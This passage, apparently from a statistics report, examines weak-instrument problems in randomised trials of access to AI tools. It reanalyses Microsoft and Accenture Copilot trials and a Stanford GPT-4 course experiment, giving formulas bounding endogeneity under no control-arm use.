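Researchers can often strengthen the instrument more by changing who enters the trial than by recruiting more people. Doyle suggests assigning treatment only after people have agreed to participate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees would use an AI system if offered it. Randomising everyone gives 500 people per arm, 20% take-up and an F of 125. If a sign-up step first removes 750 employees who would never have used the system, the trial has 125 people per arm, 80% take-up and an F of 500. This smaller trial has the same power as the original design would have with 4,000 people.

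This kind of screening leaves the complier effect unchanged, because the same 200 people are the compliers in both designs, but it changes the ITT effect, which no longer describes an offer to the whole workforce. A run-in period, in which people must complete some preliminary work before randomisation, can identify people willing to use the system more reliably than a consent form. But it may also remove some people who would have used the system, and if it involves the AI system itself, it may teach people later assigned to the control arm to use AI.

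Training and reminders raise take-up directly. McKenzie advises aiming for at least 75–80% in most programmes, but sees less reason to push from 90% to 100% when people decide whether to participate based on what they expect to gain. However, training bundled with access can easily violate the exclusion restriction, and so can a reminder to use AI before class, because it also reminds people to prepare. Giving both arms the same general training and reminders reduces this risk. In the online experiment on education gaps, the researchers gave only the treated group a tutorial, but they kept its practice exercise simple and unrelated to the task so that it would teach people only how to use the assistant.

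Uneven allocation can also increase the number of users. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes a trial that assigned about 65% of students to an AI practice platform and 35% to other activities, partly to collect enough data on usage. With no control-arm use, moving from an even split to 65:35 raises F by 30%. But the ITT estimate becomes less precise, as if the trial had lost 9% of its participants. Since low power is usually the more serious problem, an even split is better unless researchers need the usage data.

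### Limiting use among controls

Blocking AI for the control arm is the most direct way to protect the difference in take-up. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocking sites across a network and physically separating the two arms. They also pointed out that paying participants for performance makes a trial more realistic but tempts controls to cheat.

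Blocking AI tools can make the control condition artificial. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), controls could use Google, but the researchers blocked the major AI sites and disabled the AI features in search. They acknowledge that students normally search differently. The ChatGPT group could not use a search engine, so the experiment compares AI with search and does not measure what AI adds to a student's usual tools.

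People may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced software developers to do some of their tasks with AI and others without. An increasing share of developers did not want to give up AI for half of their work, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without it. Lower pay than in METR's previous study may have contributed. METR thinks its estimate of the benefit was probably biased downwards because the missing people and tasks had the most to gain from AI. A ban can therefore produce a high first-stage F-statistic in a sample that excludes the keenest users. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay, which would improve compliance but cost more per hour and reveal less about everyday work.

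Logging AI use is less intrusive than blocking it. Logging does not reduce use in the control arm, but it lets researchers measure that use, which an unbiased IV estimate requires. However, it reduces participants' privacy and, if they know researchers are watching, changes their behaviour somewhat. Interviewees also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when controls can admit to using AI without penalty. This is an easy way to get more honest reports. They proposed it partly so that researchers could exclude the people who confess, but excluding them would undo the randomisation. It is better to keep them in the control arm and count them as users.

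If older AI systems are widely available, a trial can leave them available to both arms and randomise access to a newer model that controls cannot get. Only use of the new model then counts as use, so control-arm use falls from 50% to zero. In the example with 500 people per arm and 60% take-up, this raises F from 10 to 750. The trial also resembles the decision that a company or regulator faces when a new model is about to be released.

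The effect is smaller and harder to detect because the trial compares the new model with the old ones. If the new model improves outcomes by 0.1 SD among the people who use it, the trial needs about 4,400 people per arm at 60% take-up, even though its instrument is strong. The trial also needs the developer to withhold the model from controls and leave it unchanged until the trial ends. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees reported that models sometimes change without notice during a study.

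## How much selection into AI use can distort the test

The first-stage F depends only on how many people use the system. The t-test's false-rejection rate depends on F and on the endogeneity ρ, which in an access trial reflects how users differ from non-users. A 5% test over-rejects only if |ρ| is above 0.565. When no one in the control group can use the system, the trial's design limits how large ρ can be.

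### A ceiling on ρ when no control uses the system

The derivation starts from a test of zero effect and needs five assumptions:

- The trial assigns individuals, whose use and outcomes are independent of one another.
- No control uses the system.
- Neither access nor use changes anyone's outcome, so outcomes have the same distribution in both arms.
- The analyst does not adjust for covariates.
- Both arms are large enough for the normal approximation.

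Let n1 and n0 be the sizes of the offered and control arms, p the take-up in the offered arm, σ the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, and r the correlation between use and outcome within the offered arm. Take-up in the control arm is always zero, so all the sampling error in the first stage comes from the offered arm. The ITT estimate has sampling error from both arms. This gives

SE(take-up)² = p(1 − p)/n1

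SE(ITT)² = σ²/n1 + σ²/n0

Cov = r × σ × √(p(1 − p))/n1

When the hypothesised effect is zero, ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard errors, which simplifies to

ρ = r × √(n0/(n0 + n1))

With equal arms, half the variance of the ITT estimate comes from the control arm and is unrelated to take-up. So even if r were 1, ρ would be only √0.5, or 0.707, which is below the 0.76 at which Angrist and Kolesár find that the false-rejection rate can reach 10%. In the normal model with ρ at 0.707, the rate peaks at about 7.5% when the population F is 2 to 3. Similarly, in the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, the rate at an F of 5 never exceeded 6.9%, and it was above 5% only when the error correlation was 0.7.

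The same ceiling applies when AI does have an effect. To test the true complier effect β, the analyst subtracts β from each user's outcome, which returns the users' average to what it would have been without AI. Let G be the gap, without AI, between the average outcomes of compliers and never-takers. This gap accounts for p(1 − p)G² of the variance of the adjusted outcome in each arm, and

ρ² = [p(1 − p)G²/n1] ÷ [V1/n1 + V0/n0]

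where V1 and V0 are the variances of the adjusted outcome in the offered and control arms. Neither variance can be smaller than p(1 − p)G², so |ρ| still cannot exceed √(n0/(n0 + n1)). This holds even if AI helps some users and harms others. In an equal-arm trial with no control-arm use, the usual 95% interval therefore covers the true effect at least about 92.5% of the time, however low take-up is, as long as the normal approximation holds.

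### How different users would have to be

The correlation r is hard to judge directly, but it depends on a more familiar quantity. If g is the gap in outcomes, in SDs, between people who would use the system and people who would not, then

r = g × √(p(1 − p))

With equal arms, the test over-rejects only if r is above about 0.80. The table shows what this threshold means at different levels of take-up. The last column gives the largest possible gap if scores are normally distributed, which occurs when the top scorers are exactly the people who use the system.

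| Take-up | ρ if the gap is 1 SD | Gap needed for over-rejection | Largest possible gap with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 3.67 SD | 2.17 SD |
| 10% | 0.21 | 2.66 SD | 1.95 SD |
| 25% | 0.31 | 1.85 SD | 1.69 SD |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.60 SD | 1.60 SD |
| 80% | 0.28 | 2.00 SD | 1.75 SD |

At 50% take-up, the two gaps are equal to two decimal places. If everyone above the median used AI and nobody below it did, r would be 0.798 and ρ would be 0.564, just below the limit of 0.565. So with equal arms, no AI use in the control arm and normally distributed scores, the 5% t-test of the hypothesis that AI has no effect on anyone does not over-reject at any take-up rate.

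Other outcomes allow larger gaps between users and non-users. Suppose that 10% of participants finish a hard task and 10% of the offered arm use AI. The test would over-reject only if about 82% of users and 2% of non-users finished even though AI had no effect. This could happen if only experts used the AI system, but that would be extreme selection.

When take-up is below 50%, reducing it further lowers F and also lowers ρ for a given gap. A gap of 1.25 SD gives a ρ of 0.44 at 50% take-up, 0.27 at 10% and 0.19 at 5%. So as the instrument gets weaker, ρ falls further below the values at which a weak instrument causes false positives. At these lower values of ρ, a weak instrument makes the test conservative.

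A trial's results can also show whether selection has made the effect of use look more significant than the ITT effect. If nobody in the control arm uses AI, this happens exactly when users in the offered arm lead non-users in that arm by more than half the IV estimate. Suppose a trial with 150 people per arm has an ITT effect of 0.226 SD, which is just significant. At 10% take-up the IV estimate is 2.26 SD, so users must lead by more than 1.13 SD. At 50% take-up a lead of 0.23 SD is enough, but the first-stage F is then about 150, and the t-statistics for the IV and ITT estimates will usually be close.

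If people who are struggling are the most likely to use AI, g and ρ are negative. The limits are the same, but the test then tends to err towards finding harm.

### Designs that weaken the protection

Control-arm use removes the ceiling, because chance differences in who is inclined to use AI now affect take-up and outcomes in both arms. If the arms are equal and users lead non-users by the same gap g in each, then

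ρ = g × √([p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)]/2)

where p1 and p0 are take-up in the offered and control arms. When the two rates are nearly equal, ρ is nearly equal to r and can approach 1.

A small offered arm has a similar effect, because a large control arm adds little noise to the ITT estimate. Offering access to one participant in ten raises the ceiling to 0.95. If a trial offers access to at least 69% of its participants, the ceiling is below 0.565, so with no control-arm use the 5% test cannot over-reject.

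The next table applies these formulas to trials with 1,000 participants.

| Take-up (offered, control) | People (offered, control) | First-stage F | ρ if users lead by 1 SD | Lead needed for over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 500, 500 | 56 | 0.21 | 2.7 SD |
| 10%, 0% | 100, 900 | 11 | 0.28 | 2.0 SD |
| 60%, 20% | 500, 500 | 200 | 0.45 | 1.3 SD |
| 60%, 50% | 500, 500 | 10 | 0.49 | 1.1 SD |
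| 95%, 90% | 500, 500 | 9 | 0.26 | 2.2 SD |

The fourth design is the most worrying because it combines a weak instrument with a high ρ. The third has almost as high a ρ, but a population F of about 200 is enough to prevent over-rejection at the 5% level whatever ρ is. In the last design almost everyone uses AI, so the instrument is weak, but the few non-users would have to be very different from everyone else for selection to distort the test much.

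Adjusting for covariates reduces the SD against which the gap is measured. If past performance explains 80% of the variance in scores, the remaining SD is 0.45 of the original. At 50% take-up with equal arms, a gap of 0.71 original SDs is then enough for over-rejection, provided past performance explains none of the gap and does not predict use. In practice, past performance would probably explain some of the gap, since people who did well before often differ from others in their use of AI. Adjustment can therefore raise or lower ρ, so the analyst should calculate it from the adjusted data.

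Assignment by team can also raise ρ. Lee and colleagues explain that with clustered errors, the relevant correlation is between group totals, not individual values. Suppose teams have ten members who all make the same choice about AI, and scores have a within-team correlation of 0.2. The SD of team averages is then 0.53 times the SD of individual scores, so a gap of 0.5 individual SD between users and non-users equals 0.94 SD of team averages. At 50% take-up, this raises ρ from 0.18 to 0.33.

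If AI's effect varies between people, the ceiling stays the same, but the formula that gives ρ from r can fail because the variance in the offered arm changes. If AI brought all its users to the same score without changing their average, that variance would fall and ρ would rise. With normally distributed control scores and equal arms, the highest possible ρ would rise from 0.564 to about 0.60, which is high enough for the test to over-reject slightly.

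Nonzero hypothesised effects need more care because each implies its own ρ. Van de Sijpe and Windmeijer (2023) note in *On the power of the conditional likelihood ratio and related tests* that endogeneity changes with the effect if the variances of the ITT and first-stage errors stay fixed, as they do in any one trial's data.

In the invented trial with 150 people per arm, take-up was 10% and users scored 0.94 SD above non-users. The AR interval for the effect of use ran from 0.26 to 5.67 SD, which implies a ρ from 0.15 to −0.72. The second value exceeds the ceiling of 0.707 in magnitude, so an effect of 5.67 SD conflicts with the rest of the data. Without AI, users would have had to score 4.7 SD below non-users. But the control arm contains the same mix of people, and with 10% compliers and an SD of 1, the gap there can be at most 3.3 SD. Ignoring sampling error, the effect can therefore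 be at most 4.3 SD, or 2.9 SD if control scores are normally distributed. This argument depends on the exclusion restriction, and with only 15 users the sampling error is considerable.

No limit on ρ helps when there are very few users, because the normal approximation behind the rejection rates then fails.

### Judgement or guarantee

Angrist and Kolesár defend the ordinary t-test by arguing that ρ is rarely large. Their approximation is

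ρ ≈ (SD of treatment ÷ SD of outcome) × (ordinary regression estimate − true effect)

A researcher who can bound the true effect can therefore bound ρ. For the study of schooling and wages, Angrist and Kolesár assume that the true return to schooling is at most double the ordinary estimate, which keeps |ρ| below about 0.41. They also consider how a third child affects whether mothers work. About 57% of women with two children worked, so a third child could not lower employment by more than 57 percentage points, and |ρ| is at most 0.39.

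Their third example, on class size, is less reassuring. Assuming that a reduction of about seven pupils raises scores by no more than half an SD, they get a limit of 0.51 from the approximation, but a more exact formula gives 0.57, slightly above 0.565. The largest ρ they estimate in the three studies, 0.47, also comes from the class-size data, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.64.

How well this method works depends on take-up in each arm. Suppose users outperform non-users by 0.5 SD, and a reader believes only that the effect of AI is between −1 and 2 SD. Without AI, users could then be anywhere from 1.5 SD ahead to 1.5 SD behind. With arms of equal size, 10% take-up in the treatment arm and none in the control arm, |ρ| is at most 0.32, so even this wide range is enough to justify the t-test. With take-up of 60% in the treatment arm and 50% in the control arm, |ρ| could be as high as 0.74.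 To justify the t-test, the reader would need a much narrower range for the effect of AI, which is what the trial was supposed to measure.

Lee and colleagues object to relying on such beliefs at all. In an early version of their paper, they note that researchers often choose instrumental variables precisely so that they can remain agnostic about ρ. The data may not rule out a large ρ either. For 24% of the specifications they collected from the *American Economic Review*, the confidence interval for ρ included values as large as 0.9 in absolute value. They recommend reporting tF or AR results as a benchmark, so that readers can see how much precision comes from an added assumption about ρ.

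This objection is weaker when no control can use the system, because the ceiling then follows from the design and the exclusion restriction, without any assumption about how well AI works. But the ceiling for equal arms does not guarantee an exact 5% test, and it offers less protection at stricter levels. For a 1% test, Lee and colleagues put the limit on |ρ| at 0.43. With equal arms and 50% take-up, a gap of 1.25 SD is enough to push |ρ| above that limit. In the normal model, when ρ is at the ceiling of 0.707, a nominal 1% test can reject a true hypothesis about 3% of the time. Researchers who adopt the 0.005 level suggested for new claims about AI therefore have more reason to be wary of the t-test.

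Limiting ρ does not answer Keane and Neal's objection that the test's errors are lopsided. They would replace it with the AR test even when the instrument is strong. Kaliski, Keane and Neal (2025), in *The Power Asymmetry in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, extend the argument to studies in which the chance of treatment jumps at a cut-off, such as a qualifying exam score. They conclude that researchers should judge significance from the ITT regression alone. They point out that, for a zero effect, this test is identical to the one a researcher could run if the true first stage were known.

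In one example, Kaliski and colleagues re-examined a study of how cholera deaths affected rents, where the IV-type estimate was far from the ordinary regression estimate. The effect was not significant in the t-test, but it was significant in the ITT regression under one of the two standard methods for such designs. They calculate that a test based on the ITT regression has at least five times the power of the t-test in this setting.

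In access trials with low take-up and no control-arm use, selection makes the test lopsided mainly by causing it to miss harm. Suppose a trial has equal arms, 10% take-up, a population F of 17 and users who would score 1 SD higher even without AI. If AI has no effect, the normal model gives a 2.3% chance of a significant benefit and a 0.4% chance of significant harm. A symmetrical test would give 2.5% for each. Selection has not inflated false positives here, but it has made the test much less likely to detect harm, including real harm.

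With take-up of 60% and 50% in a trial of 1,000 people, the same 1 SD lead gives a ρ of about 0.5 and a false-positive rate of about 4%, with nearly all the false positives in the direction of benefit. Keane and Neal's advice matters more here, and following it takes little extra work because the researchers already have the ITT result. Lee and colleagues also accept that the ITT regression is enough to test for a zero effect. The choice between the usual, tF and AR intervals then affects only what researchers can conclude about the size of the effect.

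## The Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

Three trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, combined low take-up, assignment by team and controls who later gained access. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Their headline estimate is that using Copilot raised completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The t-statistic is 2.53, so the result is significant at the 5% level. An appendix gives an intention-to-treat (ITT) effect of 4.66%, which is not significant.

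The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. The result therefore does not measure what current AI does for developers.

### How the companies ran the trials

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
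| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Assignment | Partly by team | By individual | By team |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and nudges from managers | None |

Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of its participants. It randomised 616 developers individually and 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people, and the researchers later excluded some of them. Only 8.5% of the offered arm signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. Ten controls also adopted Copilot early. The company ended the trial sooner than planned because controls were asking for access. By January 2024, adoption was 75.6% in the offered arm and 64.0% in the control arm.

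At Accenture, 61.7% of those offered Copilot had taken it up before the control group got access. The third company randomised only the order of invitations and invited everyone within about six weeks, so the difference between early and late teams was short-lived.

The main outcome is the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a batch of finished code that a developer submits for review. The average was below one a week at all three companies, and most developers submitted none in a typical week, which makes the data very noisy. All effects are percentages of the control group's average before the trial.

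A developer counts as a user from the first time they use Copilot, even if they later stop. In the early months at Microsoft, developers counted as users once they registered. The estimated effect of use is therefore the effect of having adopted Copilot, averaged over people who kept using it and people who tried it once.

### Giving more weight to weeks with a larger adoption gap

The researchers observed developers for up to a year after the controls gained access. In an ordinary IV regression those later weeks weaken the instrument, because being offered Copilot in 2022 says little about who was using it in 2024. Cui and colleagues instead use a weighted IV regression:

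1. Remove each developer's average and each week's average from both output and use.
2. Weight each week by the difference in adoption between the arms in that week.
3. Estimate the effect of use from the weighted data, with assignment as the instrument.

At Microsoft this puts the most weight on the weeks around March 2023, after the reminders and before most controls could adopt.

Cui and colleagues weighted weeks by the gap in take-up between the treated and control groups so that they could use all the data. They had many developers but little statistical power, because take-up was low, the trials were short and output was noisy. Dropping every week after the controls gained access would have discarded weeks in which a useful gap remained, and any cut-off would have been somewhat arbitrary.

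The researchers acknowledge that weighting can change the effect being estimated. If Copilot has the same effect in every week, the weights only improve precision. If its effect changes, perhaps because the tool improves or developers learn to use it, the estimate mostly reflects the heavily weighted weeks. At Microsoft, many of the users in those weeks had only just responded to a reminder.

### Weighting people by predicted compliance

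Cui and colleagues adapted their method from one that weights people instead of weeks. Coussens and Spiess (2021), in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*, start from the fact that never-takers and always-takers add noise to an IV estimate but no information about the effect. An analyst can predict from characteristics such as job grade how likely each person is to be a complier. The predicted probability for people with characteristics x is

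α(x) = take-up in the offered arm among people with x − take-up in the control arm among people with x

Each person then gets a weight of α(x) in the IV regression. If the noise and the effect of use are the same for everyone, these weights give the most precise estimate available from a single randomised offer. With 10% compliers and perfect predictions, weighting would improve precision as much as a tenfold increase in sample size would.

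Real predictions are much less accurate. Suppose staff are split evenly between juniors and seniors, and 40% of juniors and 10% of seniors are compliers. Weighting by these rates reduces the variance of the IV estimate by about 26%.

Weighting by compliance also changes the effect being estimated. The ordinary complier effect already weights each group by its number of compliers, so this counts the compliance rate twice. If use raises output by 0.2 SD for juniors and 0.8 SD for seniors, the complier effect is 0.32 SD but the weighted effect is 0.24 SD. Huntington-Klein (2020), in *Instruments with Heterogeneous Effects*, calls the weighted effect the "super-local" average treatment effect and describes a trade-off between bias and localness. Coussens and Spiess argue that the weighted estimate will often still be closer to the ordinary complier effect than the unweighted estimate, because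 the reduction in noise outweighs the shift.

Estimating the weights from the same data can cause a more serious problem. If the analyst divides the sample into many small groups, chance will put more of the willing users in the offered arm in some of them. Those groups then appear to have high compliance and get large weights, but comparing their arms partly compares willing users with everyone else. This brings back selection bias, much as in the regression with 180 random instruments.

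Coussens and Spiess simulated trials of 1,000 people, a quarter of them compliers. With a poor predictor of compliance and 50 groups of 20 people, the nominal 95% interval covered the true effect only 81–90% of the time, depending on the simulated setting. Cross-fitting, which predicts each person's compliance from a model trained on other people, restored coverage to about 95%. But with 50 groups, it made the typical error larger than in the unweighted regression. A machine-learning model with cross-fitting reduced the typical error by about 30% when the predictor was good and 5% when it was poor. These simulations show that overfitting in the first stage, which Huntington-Klein considers acceptable, can make intervals too narrow.

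Overfitting should be slight in the Copilot trials because Cui and colleagues estimate one weight per week from all of a company's developers, and because the weekly gaps at Microsoft were large relative to their sampling error during the trial.

### From 4.66% to 26.08%

Cui and colleagues combine the companies' estimates, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. The figures marked with an asterisk are weighted the same way but leave out the third company, to separate its contribution from the effect of weighting.

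| Estimate for pull requests | Companies | Weeks | Effect (standard error) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITT | Microsoft and Accenture | Before controls adopted | 4.66% (3.56) | 1.31 |
| IV | Microsoft and Accenture | Before controls adopted | 20.16% (14.37) | 1.40 |
| IV* | Microsoft and Accenture | All | 13.7% (16.1) | 0.85 |
| IV | All three | All | 18.73% (15.1) | 1.24 |
| Weighted IV* | Microsoft and Accenture | All | 24.3% (10.6) | 2.29 |
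| Weighted IV | All three | All | 26.08% (10.3) | 2.53 |

The headline estimate is 21.4 points above the ITT effect. About 15.5 of those points come from estimating the effect of using Copilot rather than the effect of being offered it, which would raise the estimate however strong the instrument was. The weighting and the longer sample period together add another 4, and including the third company adds the last 2.

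Moving from ITT to IV hardly changes the evidence against a zero effect. At Microsoft the t-statistic is 1.02 for the ITT effect and 1.01 for the IV estimate, and at Accenture both are 0.98. The combined t-statistic rises from 1.31 to 1.40 only because the IV average gives Accenture more weight.

The combined estimate for the two companies is statistically significant only with weighting, which raises it from 13.7% to 24.3% and cuts the standard error from 16.1 to 10.6. Both changes are needed for significance, since an estimate of 13.7% with the smaller standard error would have a t-statistic of only 1.3. At Microsoft, weighting almost halves the standard error, from 24.8 to 12.9, which is equivalent to nearly quadrupling the sample.

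Simply dropping the later weeks helps much less. Microsoft's standard error for the 29 weeks before the controls adopted was 22.0, because take-up was low for most of that period too. The ratio of the ITT effect to the IV estimate implies an average adoption gap of only 17.6 percentage points over those weeks, even though 44.2% of the offered arm had adopted by the end.

The rise in the estimate could easily be due to chance. The weighted and unweighted estimates differ by 10.7 points, and that difference has a standard error of about 12 if the effect is constant and the weighted estimate is close to the most precise available. Weighting can also lower an estimate, as it did for the share of Microsoft reviewers who approved a pull request, where the estimated effect fell from 24.0% to 9.9%.

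### A large effect on builds at Accenture

The clearest ITT effect on output in these trials is on builds, the number of times developers compiled their code. At Accenture, being offered Copilot raised builds by 56.45% (standard error 13.79), and the IV estimate for the same weeks is 111.90% (27.77). The t-statistics are 4.1 and 4.0, so the conclusion that access to Copilot raised builds does not depend on instrumental variables.

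At Accenture, the gap in adoption between developers offered Copilot and controls averaged about 50 percentage points before the controls got access. With roughly 194 developers offered Copilot and 122 controls, this gap gives a first-stage F of about 190, well above the strictest cut-off of 104.7.

The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17.4% in the weighted IV regression, and Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. The ITT effect on pull requests at Accenture was 9.41% with a standard error of 9.65, so there is little evidence that the increase in builds led to more finished work.

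### Estimating the missing first-stage F

Cui and colleagues report no first-stage F in the 2025 version of the study or in the online appendix to the *Management Science* version. The *Management Science* version also cites no work on testing with weak instruments. For Microsoft, which has 64% of the weight in the headline estimate, F can be estimated from take-up with the formula for counts.

The next table assumes that about half of the 1,521 developers were offered Copilot and uses the original mix of individuals and teams. The three F columns differ in how similar they assume teammates' adoption decisions were.

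| Point in the Microsoft trial | Gap in adoption | F if developers decided independently | F if the within-team correlation was 0.2 | F if each team acted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 8 points | 59 | 35 | 14 |
| Average of the first 29 weeks | 17.6 points | 150 | 90 | 34 |
| Mid-March 2023 | 41 points | 510 | 300 | 120 |
| January 2024 | 11.6 points | 25 | 15 | 6 |

The instrument was about 20 times as strong in March 2023 as in January 2024, which supports the decision to weight the weeks. The last two columns could be somewhat too high, because some Microsoft teams were probably larger than reported. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), a presentation of earlier results, lists 688 separately assigned groups or individuals at Microsoft, fewer than the reported team sizes imply. If some teams were larger, the lowest figure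 for the first 29 weeks might be about 20 instead of 34.

The published standard errors allow a second estimate. Rearranging the usual formula for the standard error of an IV estimate b gives

F = (b² − 2bλ) ÷ [SE(b)² − (SE(ITT) ÷ difference in take-up)²]

where λ is roughly what an ordinary regression of output on use would report. For λ, a reasonable choice is the non-experimental estimate that Cui and colleagues give for developers' first three months with Copilot, which is 2.2% for pull requests, 4.2% for commits (smaller saved changes to code) and 4.4% for builds. The implied F for the first 29 weeks is then 33, 32 and 39. These figures should agree, since all three outcomes share one first stage, and they do.

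Setting λ to zero instead gives an F of 42 to 60, and using the larger non-experimental estimates for the whole period gives 13 to 29. Rounding in the published numbers adds error. For the unweighted instrument, before the control group adopted Copilot, an F of 30 to 60 seems most likely, though it could perhaps be anywhere from 13 to 150. The weighted instrument is probably stronger, because it relies more on the weeks with a large gap in adoption between the two groups.

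### Applying tF to the headline

Lee and colleagues designed the tF procedure for a single IV estimate, so applying it to an average of three trials is only approximate. Under this approximation, a t-statistic of 2.53 is significant at the 5% level if F is at least about 22. With an F of 35, the critical value is about 2.3 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 50%, compared with 6% to 46% under the usual formula, so the headline result probably remains significant.

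The margin is thinner for some related results:

- The Microsoft estimate alone is 27.38% with a standard error of 12.88. Its t-statistic is 2.13, so it needs an F of about 53.
- Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants, and Copilot usage data for its controls are incomplete. Including that trial reduces the combined estimate to 21.34% (9.92). The t-statistic falls to 2.15, which needs an F of about 50.

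Both thresholds are within the likely range for Microsoft's unweighted F, so these results may or may not be significant under tF. But tF assumes the worst possible endogeneity, and endogeneity appears to be mild in these data. At a hypothesised effect of zero, the same calculations give a ρ between about 0.02 and 0.1 for Microsoft's pull requests. If F is 35, ρ would have to be about 0.77 for an ITT t-statistic below 1.96 to produce an IV t-statistic of 2.53. With a ρ near zero, the ITT t-statistic would be about 2.7, slightly higher than the ITT t-statistic for the headline estimate.

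Weak-instrument bias is an equally poor explanation for the size of the estimate. At Microsoft, it would have pulled the IV estimate of 27.38% down towards the non-experimental estimate of 7.63%. At Accenture, the non-experimental estimate is higher than the IV estimate, so any bias would be upward, but the instrument there is strong.

### How much depends on the analysts' choices

A weak instrument can therefore explain very little of the headline estimate's statistical significance, which depended on the researchers' decision to weight. They made that decision without a public plan. The companies ran the trials for their own purposes and did not pre-register them, and the registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, well after all three trials had ended. The weights depend only on adoption, so nobody could have tuned them week by week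 to produce a larger effect on output, but the researchers could still choose whether to use them.

The method of combining the companies' results also affects the size of the estimate. In the 2024 presentation, Cui and colleagues took a simple average of the three weighted estimates and reported 30.66% (standard error 14.42). Their present method, applied to the same estimates, would have given about 11% (4.2), because the Accenture estimate then had a very small standard error. The Accenture estimate has since changed from 8.69% (4.37) to 17.94% (18.72), and a simple average of the current estimates would be about 33% (16). All three combined estimates are significant at the 5% level by the usual test.

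The most useful missing estimate is an ITT effect calculated with the same weekly weights as the headline estimate. The results above suggest that it would be significant. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* comes with data files, so other researchers may be able to check this with one more regression.

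## Trials in education and customer service

Like the hospital chatbot trial, a 2023 trial in a free online programming course run from Stanford University had low take-up but a strong instrument. *The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, reports that the course offered 3,581 of the trial's 5,831 students a chat interface to GPT-4, through an email and a button on the homepage, and kept the other 2,250 as controls. By the time of an optional exam nine days later, only 510 students, or 14.2% of those offered the interface, had used it.

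No student in the control group could use the interface, so F is 510 ÷ 0.858, or about 595. Few of them are likely to have used an equivalent tool, because only about 2% of students surveyed on the same course said they had used ChatGPT.

The trial also included 180 students from countries that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index. In this subgroup, 16 of the 111 students offered access used it. Take-up was almost the same, at 14.4%, but F was only about 19.

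### Exam scores when more than half the exams are missing

Only 45.8% of students took the exam, so any estimate of the effect on scores depends on how the analyst treats the missing scores. In one analysis, Nie and colleagues left them out, which is valid if missing the exam is unrelated to how well a student would have done. In another, they predicted the missing scores from data collected before the offer, such as age, coding experience and attendance, which is valid if students who missed the exam would have scored the same, on average, as students with the same data who took it.

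| Missing exams | Effect of the offer, in points out of 100 (90% interval) | Effect of use (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.91 (0.00 to 1.89) | 4.49 (−0.31 to 9.66) |
| Predicted | 0.67 (−0.37 to 1.72) | 6.86 (0.30 to 14.13) |

The headline figure, 6.86, has the only interval in the table that clearly excludes zero. But this is a 90% interval, so the result is significant at the 10% level and would not be at 5%. It is also not significant after Nie and colleagues' correction for testing 15 hypotheses.

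The figures in the bottom row are inconsistent, because dividing 0.67 by take-up of 14.2% gives 4.7, not 6.86. The interval widths also imply t-statistics of roughly 1.1 for the offer and 1.6 for use, which should be almost equal with an F near 595. A weak instrument cannot explain these discrepancies, so they probably come from the prediction procedure. The top row is consistent, since 20% of exam-takers in the offered arm had used GPT-4 and 0.91 ÷ 0.20 is about 4.5.

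Leaving out the missing exams has a different weakness, because the offer changed who took the exam. In the offered arm, 44.1% took it, compared with 48.4% of controls. If the offer deterred about 9% of the students who would otherwise have taken the exam, and they would have scored 10 points (half an SD) below the others, their absence alone would produce the whole 0.91-point difference. Scoring every missing exam as zero, which Nie and colleagues reject as unrealistic, would instead put the offered arm 3.3 points behind.

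The trial is early evidence about a 2023 model, and later trials provide clearer evidence about learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, run in spring 2025, permission to use AI raised scores on an immediate test by 0.28 SD. In a 2025 trial in Chile, advice on how to study with an AI assistant raised final exam grades by 0.22 SD. An earlier trial that only encouraged students to use the assistant found no clear effect.

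### A direct effect of the offer

The Stanford trial's firmest result is a drop in exam participation of 4.3 percentage points (standard error 1.3), which remains significant after correction for 15 tests. If the whole drop came from students who used GPT-4, the IV estimate would be −4.3 divided by the first stage of 0.142, or about −30 points. With a first-stage F of 595, the 95% interval would run from roughly −49 to −11.

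This estimate is hard to believe. It implies that without GPT-4, 93% of users would have taken the exam, compared with the 62% who did. Among non-users, 41% took it, though the two groups had differed little in attendance, coding skill or experience before the offer.

A likelier explanation is that the offer itself discouraged some students. About 78% of students offered access opened the email, so most of those who saw the offer never used the tool. Nie and colleagues suggest that news of GPT-4 may have made programming jobs seem less secure, or put off students who distrust AI. Either effect could occur in students who never used the tool, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

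Suppose the offer changes everyone's outcome by δ, whether or not they use the system. With c for the share of compliers,

ITT effect = c × effect of use + δ

IV estimate = effect of use + δ ÷ c

At 14.2% take-up, the IV estimate multiplies any direct effect of assignment by seven, compared with only 1.5 at 66% take-up. This bias does not depend on the first-stage F. A trial with ten times as many students would have an F near 6,000 and a narrower confidence interval, but the same bias.

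Weak-instrument corrections do not remove the bias that arises when assignment affects the outcome directly. A direct effect shifts the Anderson-Rubin (AR) interval as much as it shifts the estimate, and the tF procedure only changes the width of the interval around the estimate.

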